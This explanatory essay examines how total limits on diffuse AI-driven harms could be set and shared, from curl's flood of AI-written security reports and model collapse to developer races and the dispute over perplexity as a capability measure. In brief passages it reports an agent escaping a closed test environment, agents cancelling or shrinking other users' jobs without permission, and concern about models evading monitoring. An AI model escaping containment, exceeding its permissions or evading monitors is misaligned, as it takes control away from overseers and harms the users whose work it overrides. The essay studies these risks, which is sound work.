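Curl is a free program for transferring data, which runs on billions of devices and has a small team of maintainers. Anyone can report a security flaw to them, and the project used to pay a bounty for real ones. In 2025 AI tools made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist. According to LWN, a Linux news site, the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, at first asked people submitting reports to declare their use of AI, banned offenders, and shamed them publicly. People stopped admitting they had used AI after three or four reports, and those he banned could open new accounts the next day. The public shaming helped a little.

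| Date | Change at curl |
| --- | --- |
| 1 February 2026 | Ends the bounty |
| March 2026 | Returns to its earlier reporting platform, without the bounty |
| July 2026 | Accepts no security reports for the whole month |
| October 2026 | Limits each contributor to two open code proposals |
| 26 October 2026 | Moves reports of low and medium severity to a public list |

The false reports then largely disappeared, but the overload got worse. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, put the number of reports at about double the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. About 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. By summer the project needed a rest, and Stenberg announced the July closure in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In late October about ten new reports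 a day arrived for several days in a row, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that the project had signed up for sent a single automated email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026).

The reviewers' work therefore accumulates whether or not the reports are any good. With a limit on worthless AI-written reports, the problem would have appeared to end in March. The team also can't discard reports just because they involve AI. Stenberg (2026) points out in *ignore the slop* that ignoring real flaws would leave curl's users vulnerable.

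Queues also have a threshold. Suppose a team can handle ten reports a week on average, and the reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time.

| Reports arriving each week | Average time until the team has dealt with a report |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.4 days |
| 8 | 3.5 days |
| 9 | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks |
| 11 | No stable average; the backlog grows by about one report a week |

Going from five reports to nine adds less than a week to the wait, but at eleven the team never catches up. Unlike most thresholds in nature, this one can be found in advance, by comparing how many reports arrive with how many the team completes.

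It is also usually reversible. After a year at 11 reports a week, the backlog would be about 50. If arrivals then fell to nine a week, the team would clear it in about another year, so there would be a lag but no hysteresis. Hysteresis would appear if the strain drove away a fifth of the team. The rest could handle only eight reports a week, so the backlog would keep growing even at nine, a rate the full team could manage.

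Curl's history fits a load that grew gradually until it exceeded the team's capacity. The sudden events were the team's own decisions, and the team was able to reopen the channel after July. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. That is the warning sign, because reopening the channel would be much harder if they left.

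### Rationing at arXiv and the National Institutes of Health

Other institutions acted before reaching that point. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced that each researcher could submit no more than six grant applications a year, starting in September. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. In October 2025 arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review, stopped considering computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Its moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and AI had made them quick to write.

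Neither case is evidence of a threshold. The workload was growing, and each institution chose a moment to ration access.

These rules control the total only loosely, like a cap on each stream into a lake. If most researchers now send the National Institutes of Health one or two applications a year, AI could help them all send six, and the total would multiply without anyone breaking the rule. Curl's limit of two open proposals has the same weakness. The arXiv rule reduces its moderators' work, but passes some of it to reviewers at journals and conferences, who may also be overloaded.

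### Training data and model collapse

AI models learn largely from text on the internet, and a growing share of that text comes from other AI models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models can degrade when each one learns from the output of the one before, which they called "model collapse". Rare words and facts disappeared first, and later generations produced nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in the training data.

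Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that the result depends on throwing the old data away. They analysed two versions of a simple statistical model. In the first, each generation learns only from the previous generation's output. In the second, each generation learns from the original data and the output of all earlier generations. The table shows the error, with the first generation's error set at 1.

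| Generation | Old data replaced | Old data kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

When developers keep the old data, generation *n* adds only 1/*n*² as much error as the first, because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. The total never exceeds about 1.645 times the first generation's error. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern. Even when developers replace the old data, the error in the mathematical model rises steadily without a jump. No generation marks a threshold, so "collapse" is a misleading name for what happens in that model.

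Later research is more mixed. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found in *Strong Model Collapse* that a model can stop improving as its training set grows even if only 1% of the data is poor synthetic data. In a 2025 study, Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models. Mixing one part AI-rephrased web text with two parts ordinary text made training faster, but mixtures that included textbook-style text written entirely by AI showed some of the expected damage. Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in use by 2025, some of which conflict.

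AI models have continued to improve through 2026 while machine-written text has spread. That is strong evidence against an imminent collapse, but weaker evidence that the spread is harmless, because developers filter what they collect. A developer can measure the share of synthetic text it adds to its own training data, but measuring the share on the open web is much harder because no detector reliably identifies AI writing. Developers can undo damage to a model by retraining on archived human text, as long as somebody keeps the archives. Models are more exposed in languages with little human writing online, because developers have less human text to retrain on.

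### Skills that people stop practising

Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight them on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. Relying on AI is a plausible explanation for the drop, but the study was not randomised, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload may have contributed.

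Two randomised experiments give stronger evidence about people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey and gave some of them an AI chatbot while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

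In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a similar result for 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Developers who asked the AI to explain things did much better than those who had it do the work.

These studies show that reliance on AI can weaken skills, and that the way people use it matters. They can't reveal a threshold because they compare people with and without AI, or with two kinds of AI, and don't vary the amount of reliance. An experiment could have doctors use AI in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their examinations and then test them without it. A sharp fall in scores between two neighbouring groups would suggest a threshold. The studies did not test whether the lost skill returned with practice.

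A profession could have a threshold even if its individual members do not. Suppose a medical speciality needs at least five experts to run its training programme. If the number falls from 50 to 20, the profession can still recover by training more people. If it falls to four, training stops, and using less AI later won't restart it. A profession could move in this direction if people and companies stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, a process Kulveit and colleagues describe. The number of qualified teachers would be a good control variable, but the argument for this kind of threshold has no documented case behind it so far.

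### Advice that nobody checks

Reliance on AI can also weaken oversight. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines AI systems that can only give advice. Before releasing one, a developer might check that no single answer could do much harm. But the harm also depends on how often people act on answers without checking them, which changes as they come to trust the system. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, ten of them wrong, and checking an answer always reveals a mistake. Someone who checks 90% of the answers will act on about one wrong answer. If trust reduces the checking to 10%, that number rises to about nine, even though the answers are no worse. Testing each answer separately would miss this increase, just as testing each stream separately missed the danger to Lake Veluwe.

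Managers could measure oversight by planting errors and counting how many their reviewers catch. Airports already test security staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. A falling catch rate would be evidence of weaker oversight, but nobody has shown that oversight suddenly fails below some catch rate. An organisation could probably reverse the decline by giving reviewers more time and practice, as long as it still had people who knew enough to check the work.

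*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that users might come to hold distorted beliefs or act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The paper connects these cases to gradual disempowerment. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the values expressed in the teams' work drift from those of their human members, more and more important work could stop reflecting human values. The rate of such conversations may be an early indicator of that drift, but it can't be used to tell how much drift a society could reverse.

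### Systemic environmental harm

In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment for a German research project, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) separate the resources AI consumes from the harm it does by changing how other industries work. For example, AI might make oil extraction cheaper and so increase the amount of oil people burn. They describe these indirect effects as nonlinear and potentially irreversible, but say measurements of them are uncertain. Their evidence is a literature review with six illustrative interviews, so it supports the existence of such effects better than any particular threshold. The direct effects are easier to handle. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a data centre warms the planet as much as any other tonne, so it already counts against the carbon budget. Schön and colleagues want governments to align AI development with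 the planetary boundaries, which would use existing control variables.

### Where a limit would have something to measure

A usable control variable has to be measurable and closely tied to the harm. It doesn't need to have a threshold, since people can also limit a harm that rises smoothly.

| Harm | Best available control variable | Evidence of an abrupt shift | Reversible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
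| Overloaded review | Reports arriving compared with reports completed | Yes, when arrivals exceed capacity | Yes, unless reviewers leave |
| Degraded training data | Share of a training set known to be human-made | Little; the damage is mostly gradual | Yes, while archives survive |
| Loss of skill | Performance without AI; number of qualified teachers | Not tested | Unknown; harder for a whole profession |
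| Weaker oversight | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Not tested | Probably, while skilled reviewers remain |
| Direct environmental harm | Carbon dioxide emissions and water use | Some, in parts of the climate and in ecosystems | Partly |
| Indirect environmental harm | None for AI's share | None specific to AI | Possibly not |
| Many harms weakening society | None | A thought experiment | Not after a collapse |
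| Gradual disempowerment | None that researchers agree on | Theoretical arguments | Not once people lack the means to recover |

Review channels have the best control variable, and a team can find the threshold from its own records. Training data, skills and oversight also have usable measures, but no known threshold. The two harms that could be existential have no usable measure. Their closest environmental parallel is novel entities. Scientists could not find a safe total for these, so they compared how fast they are produced with how fast they are tested.

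## How a total limit on AI-driven harm could be set and shared

AI developers and governments already use thresholds, but mainly to decide whether a single model is safe enough to train or release. Many models that each pass such a test can still do too much harm in total.

### Limits on one model at a time

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is the level of risk considered too high, based on the likelihood and severity of a harm. A company might decide, for instance, that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is an ability that makes a model too dangerous without further safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

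Risk thresholds are closer than capability thresholds to what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and companies have a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those when making decisions about a model.

If a limit applies to each decision separately, the total harm can still grow with the number of decisions. Some older industries have the same gap. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule under which a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, 50 million flight-hours a year would bring one such failure every 20 years on average, and 100 million would bring one every 10. If each new AI model is allowed to add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly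 chance of a biological attack, a hundred models could add one percentage point.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for leaving a margin below the level of risk that society finds intolerable, because estimates for rare disasters tend to span a broad range and safeguards may work less well than expected. They would rather set "good, not perfect" thresholds now and err on the side of safety. They also expect the most likely insidious risks to come from the cumulative effect of many AI systems, for example through automation or large-scale discrimination, but they address their recommendations mainly to developers of individual models.

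The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, also includes a safety margin. Developers who sign it agree to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The Code lets them choose the size of the margin. Anthropic set a numerical margin in its first safety policy, in 2023. It planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The tests were meant to give warning while the dangerous ability was still a sixfold increase away, so that a model could not cross the whole margin between two tests. This kind of margin guards against one model improving too quickly, but its size does not depend on how many copies of the model are running.

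Thresholds are also harder to define for diffuse harms. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about red lines, set by a third party, that would trigger an immediate halt if crossed. Between 51% and 78% agreed that these would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. Several, however, found such thresholds difficult to define, particularly for "more abstract risks like bias or effects on democratic processes". Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, but many of those who commented still doubted that companies would halt, given the competition.

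### A yearly total for AI-written submissions

Review channels have the best control variable of any AI harm, so they make a good test case. Suppose a network of volunteers checks security reports for thousands of free programs. It knows from its records that it can review 100,000 AI-written reports a year on top of those written by people. Above that level, a backlog grows and the volunteers become exhausted. At some total, so many quit that the network cannot recover even if the number of reports falls. Nobody knows that total, but it is equally likely to be anywhere from 100,000 to 200,000.

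Agents from ten developers send the reports, and each developer's agents could send up to 30,000 a year. These numbers match the ten-party example, with one unit standing for 1,000 reports.

| Rule | What it needs to know | Yearly limit | Main weakness here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious end of the range | The lowest total that might make reviewers quit for good | 100,000 | The network's capacity changes |
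| Computed buffer with a 5% risk | The odds across the range, and the size of any counting error | 105,000 | Uncounted reports use up the buffer |
| Safe minimum standard | The level to protect, and what cost is intolerable | 100,000, with exceptions | Senders can call any report urgent |
| Expected costs | The odds, the value of reports and the cost of a collapse | 125,000 if the value falls as in the earlier example | Those who gain are not those who lose |

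The cautious rule is the easiest to apply because the network can read the lower end of the range from its own records. But that figure can change. If a fifth of the reviewers left for unrelated reasons, capacity would fall to 80,000, and a limit of 100,000 would no longer be cautious. If better tools made reviewers faster, the same limit would be needlessly strict. The network should therefore recalculate the limit regularly from the number of reports it completes. It shouldn't raise the limit just because nobody has quit yet, since exhausted reviewers may carry on for months before leaving.

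A yearly total also leaves out timing. If half of the 100,000 reports arrived in the first four weeks, the backlog would reach about 42,000, and the network would need the rest of the year to clear it. A weekly limit would prevent this.

A computed buffer can allow for counting errors. Suppose the network recognises only 80% of AI-written reports. When its count reaches 105,000, the true total is about 131,000 and the chance of a collapse is 31% instead of 5%. To keep the risk at 5%, the network would have to stop at a count of 84,000. This calculation works only if the network knows what share it misses, and that share will grow as AI writing becomes harder to recognise.

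The safe minimum standard is attractive here because some reports matter a great deal. If 130,000 arrive and about 15% describe real vulnerabilities, as at curl, turning away 30,000 at random would leave about 4,500 real flaws unexamined, which could well be intolerable. Before relaxing the limit, though, the network should look for a less harmful way to keep it, such as reviewing the most serious reports first. Any exception should also depend on evidence in the report itself, such as a working demonstration of the flaw, because if senders only had to call a report critical, they would soon call most of them that.

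Balancing expected costs gives the loosest limit and a one-in-four chance of losing the network. The calculation adds everyone's gains and losses together, but developers and their customers would get most of the gains while volunteers did the extra work. Volunteers who think this is unfair may quit sooner, which would lower the threshold that the calculation took as fixed. Charging for each report would solve part of the problem if the money paid for more reviewers. It would also discourage careless reports, though it might stop a student who had found a serious flaw from reporting it.

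### Counting across copies

A limit on each agent or account has the same weakness as curl's cap on each contributor, and the weakness is worse here because one model can run as thousands of copies at once.

Counting reports by developer is better. Each developer could have an allowance of 10,000 reports covering every copy of its models, and could digitally sign each report so that the network could deduct it from the right allowance. This fails for models that anyone can download and run, because nobody sees all the copies. It may also be unfair to make a developer answer for customers who ignore its instructions.

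The network could instead count every report, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and stop accepting them when the year's places run out. It would then not need to detect AI. But agents could take all the places before people got to them, so the network would have to reserve some for people who had proved their identity.

Copies also complicate sharing because they tend to act alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes tests in which identical agents chose between shared resources. In one set of 24 runs, agents that saw the same record of an earlier success all chose the same option in every run. Suppose the review network announces that it has room for 1,000 more reports, and 5,000 copies of a model each have a report ready. All of them might send their reports, or none might. If each copy drew a private random number and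 only those in the lowest fifth sent a report, about 1,000 would arrive, usually between 940 and 1,060. The same tests included a private draw of this kind.

### A limit that somebody can enforce at the door

If all reports must pass through one network, it can enforce a shared limit by blocking further reports once the total reaches 100,000, even if developers are tempted to send more. Barrett's argument that parties won't keep to a shared limit when the threshold is uncertain doesn't apply here, because it assumes that nobody can stop a party from taking more than its share.

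The temptation returns if agents can bypass the network and write directly to each program's maintainers. Restraint then depends on the developers, and the range of possible thresholds is 100,000 reports wide, twice the dividing line. The dividing line is that high only if a collapse would cost each developer 50, but volunteers and users would suffer most of the damage. If a collapse cost each developer only 5, the dividing line would be 5,000 reports.

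Better records, such as a network survey asking reviewers when they would quit, could narrow the range somewhat, but probably not from 100,000 to 5,000.

### When developers race each other

A limit on how capable AI may become cannot be enforced at a single point, because each developer trains its own models, often in secret. Developers also gain an advantage over their rivals by exceeding the limit.

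The ability to take business from rivals further reduces how much uncertainty about the threshold a shared limit can withstand. Suppose one step forward in capability creates value worth 1 to customers and also lets the developer take business worth 3 from its rivals. The group gains 1, but the developer gains 4. If the developer would lose 50 in a catastrophe, a shared limit can hold only when the range of possible thresholds is at most 12.5 steps wide, compared with 50 steps if it couldn't take business from rivals.

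*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this combination of a commercial contest and a shared risk. In an illustrative case, three racing laboratories get through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, whereas a common rule on the share of resources they devote to research would extend it to 69 months. Removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% of the gap if that chance is 25%.

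Those percentages depend partly on the order of the calculation. Laboratories race both because they want the prize and because each ignores the risk it creates for the others, and whichever cause Gan removes first appears to explain more of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap in the more dangerous case and 44% in the other. So the contest is a large part of the problem, but making laboratories bear the risk they create for others would matter too.

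In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), breaking an agreement to slow down becomes more attractive the longer a company's internal abilities stay hidden. Suppose a company that breaks the agreement gains 1 unit a month until rivals notice, then loses 4 when they respond. It loses 1 unit overall if rivals take three months to notice, but gains 2 if they take six. This is close to Diekert's result that parties can keep to a limit if nobody keeps an extra gain for long. For AI, the delay depends on how much developers reveal about models they haven't released.

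### Whether the race is a prisoners' dilemma

An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that a high enough risk of disaster turns the race into a coordination game. In its model, two sides can each build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or wait. The first to build it wins *V* at the other's expense, unless it loses control of its AI, which happens with probability *p*. In that case, both sides lose *D*.

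If both sides wait, nothing changes and each gets 0. A side that builds while the other waits can expect:

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *D*

This is positive only if *p* is less than *V* ÷ (*V* + *D*). Below that level, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so the two are in a prisoners' dilemma. Above it, each side would rather wait if the other waits too.

| How bad disaster is compared with how good winning is | Chance of disaster above which waiting can hold |
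| --- | --- |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

The essay notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. If they also think disaster would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should be willing to wait if their rivals do. Fear of losing the race doesn't change this, because a side can't lose the race if its rival is waiting. But a side that expects its rival to build should build too, so each needs a way to verify that the other is waiting, which the essay calls the hard part.

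The argument is closer to Barrett's than its title suggests. In both, a party compares its own gain from going further with its own share of the added danger. But the essay puts all the danger into one decision, and a developer might reject that leap and still take many small steps towards it. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the next upgrade adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The developer's expected loss is 0.9% of the value of winning, so the upgrade is worthwhile if it brings in 2% of that value before rivals catch up. The rivals then copy it, which removes the advantage but leaves the added danger. After a hundred such rounds the chance of disaster is close to 10%, even if the copies add no danger of their own.

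The essay's model therefore fits a ban on one clearly defined act better than a ceiling on gradual progress. A government or developer that wanted to apply it would have to pick a recognisable step, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human approval, and agree not to take it.

### Warnings that look like tactics

In a model of this kind, a warning that raised the estimated chance of disaster from 5% to 15% could turn the race into a coordination game. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that even a limited disaster would do little to slow the race, because a developer that loses is left with almost nothing, however great the danger. The two predictions are compatible because a warning can make mutual restraint possible without giving either side a reason to expect it, and a side that expects its rival to continue will also continue.

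Rivals may also doubt the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two laboratories, each with a private warning system. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because they fear falling behind in the race, the laboratories wait for too high a level of risk before acting, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. If a laboratory discloses only its most alarming evidence, its rival also trusts shared evidence less.

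Suspicion of a rival's motives can make its warnings much less convincing. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. Its rival would raise the alarm in 90% of dangerous cases and, by mistake, in 10% of safe ones. An alarm then raises the laboratory's estimate to 50%. But if the laboratory suspects that its rival, hoping to slow it down, would raise a false alarm in 60% of safe cases, the same alarm raises the estimate only to 14%.

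In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiments on early warnings, the announcements came from the experimenters, so no player could profit from faking them. Warnings from a competitor should be less effective. In the ICML model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. This is a good argument for an independent body that can test every developer's models, and for developers to agree on the tests before any of them has bad news to report.

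### Agents that share a budget

Agents may also have to divide a limit among themselves while they work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well they do this. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight. The jobs shared a budget of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, which was too small to run them all. In one scenario with four researchers, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. The agents had to work out from their users' messages which jobs mattered most.

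The table shows the value of the work they finished, as a share of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent acting for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

The agents did badly mainly because many of them did nothing and others used tokens on jobs they never finished. When the group grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, though runs where this happened usually scored higher.

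These results suggest that agents may waste a shared limit even if they never exceed it. In the review network, 100,000 places could go to trivial reports while serious flaws waited. The results aren't evidence that agents would exceed a shared limit, because the budget was fixed.

Paliskara and colleagues found that adding an agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others improved results at every group size. In another of their settings, agents had to get code changes approved before a deadline. Teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value. This rose to 97% when they had a leader, knew which changes mattered most and dropped the least important one at the start. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the leader once they knew the order of priority. The review network could therefore publish a ranking, with flaws that attackers are already using at the top and spelling mistakes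 at the bottom, for example, and might not need anyone to direct the agents.

Rival developers would be harder to organise than the agents in the experiment. The agents' users wanted different things, but each agent could follow a common ranking without losing much. A developer whose reports rank last has a reason to dispute the ranking. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that shared systems often arise on their own, with nobody able to appoint a leader.

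### What to measure: the dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, leading developers began discussing a common limit of their own. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a control variable for it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the next piece of text a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. If it always gives a 25% chance, its perplexity is 4. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means a better model.

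overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures that OpenAI released. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. The distance from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If those abilities were dangerous, a limit at the cautious end would have to be 0.70 or higher. But OpenAI's range is a forecast of what models will be able to do, and nobody has shown that danger begins there.

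Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, followed on 30 November with a broader proposal that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

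Under this rule, a quiet period would not count as proof of safety. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke it. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that this had a "real competitive cost". The pause is some evidence that a developer will hold back on its own after a scare, but the competitive disadvantage is a reason to doubt that it would do so for long.

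Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them:

- Loss misses what models learn after their initial training on text, when developers reward them for solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 yet scored 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
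- Developers could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards more of the later, reward-based training, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models act against people's intentions.

The last point is the most serious, because it means a limit on the wrong quantity could increase the harm. The first is strong evidence against using loss alone, though it comes from a competitor's private scoring system. Another obstacle is that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that the two companies' curves can be compared only by shape, not by height. A common limit of 0.70 would therefore mean different things at different companies until an outside body tested all their models on the same hidden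 text.

Loss still has advantages over computing power, the main alternative. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who points out that much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power would miss that progress, while loss captures at least some of it.

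Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures involve the same trade-off as those proposed for novel entities. Loss can be measured early but is only distantly related to the harm, while the ability to evade monitoring is much more closely related to it but may leave little time to respond.

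Stopping when any one of several measures reaches its limit is harder to manipulate than relying on a single measure, but it causes more false alarms. If each of four measures had an independent 5% chance of stopping a safe model, at least one would stop about 19% of safe models. Developers would then press for looser limits, so they should agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm.

A capability limit also does not cap total harm, whichever measure it uses. It restricts how capable a model each developer may build, but not how many copies may run or how much work people hand over to them. Ten developers with models just below the limit could still overload every review channel in the world, so diffuse harms would need separate limits.

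### What could play the part of trade restrictions

Like the countries in the ozone treaty, developers would need a reason to keep to a limit wherever the threshold lies.

For AI-written reports, the obvious penalty is to stop accepting them. In the ten-party example, a developer that breaks its share gains 10 on average, and a year's share is worth 10. Excluding the developer for one year would therefore only cancel its gain, while excluding it for two would leave it clearly worse off. Exclusion works better in some channels than in others. A website for research papers can turn an offender away with little harm to anyone else, but a software project that ignored an offender's reports would leave its users exposed to real flaws, so the developer might not believe the threat.

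A technical standard might work better, as equipment rules did for oil tankers. Review channels could require every agent's report to carry a signature showing which developer's allowance it used. As more channels required signatures, developers would have more reason to supply them, even if no one punished those that refused. The difficulty is getting enough channels to start, but a few large websites that host many projects could bring in many of them.

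For the race between developers, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests liability for harm and windfall clauses, which are commitments to share extreme profits. Liability makes a developer bear more of the danger it creates. If each of the ten parties had to compensate the other nine for crossing the threshold, it would face the whole loss of 500 instead of 50. The dividing line would then move from 50 to 500, and a shared limit could easily hold with a range of 100. But a developer that could pay only 40 in compensation before going bankrupt would face a loss of 90, which is less than the range of 100. Courts would also struggle to decide whose contribution had caused the crossing, and liability would not help if the catastrophe left nobody to collect compensation.

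A windfall clause instead reduces how much the winner keeps. In the race between two sides, with disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, both sides can keep waiting if the chance of disaster is above 10%. If the winner had to give away half its winnings, that figure would fall to about 5%, and if it had to give away nine-tenths, to about 1%. Gan's finding that the contest explains much of the danger makes this approach promising. Its weakness is that developers and governments also race for power and prestige, which a contract can't easily divide.

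Governments could enforce an agreed limit through trade restrictions. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so governments could bar sales to developers that exceeded the limit. The chipmakers would lose revenue and their governments would lose influence, and a country that feared falling behind might exempt its own developers. The restriction would also require inspectors who could measure models before release, because a developer might otherwise reach the capabilities it was racing to build before anyone knew it had exceeded the limit.
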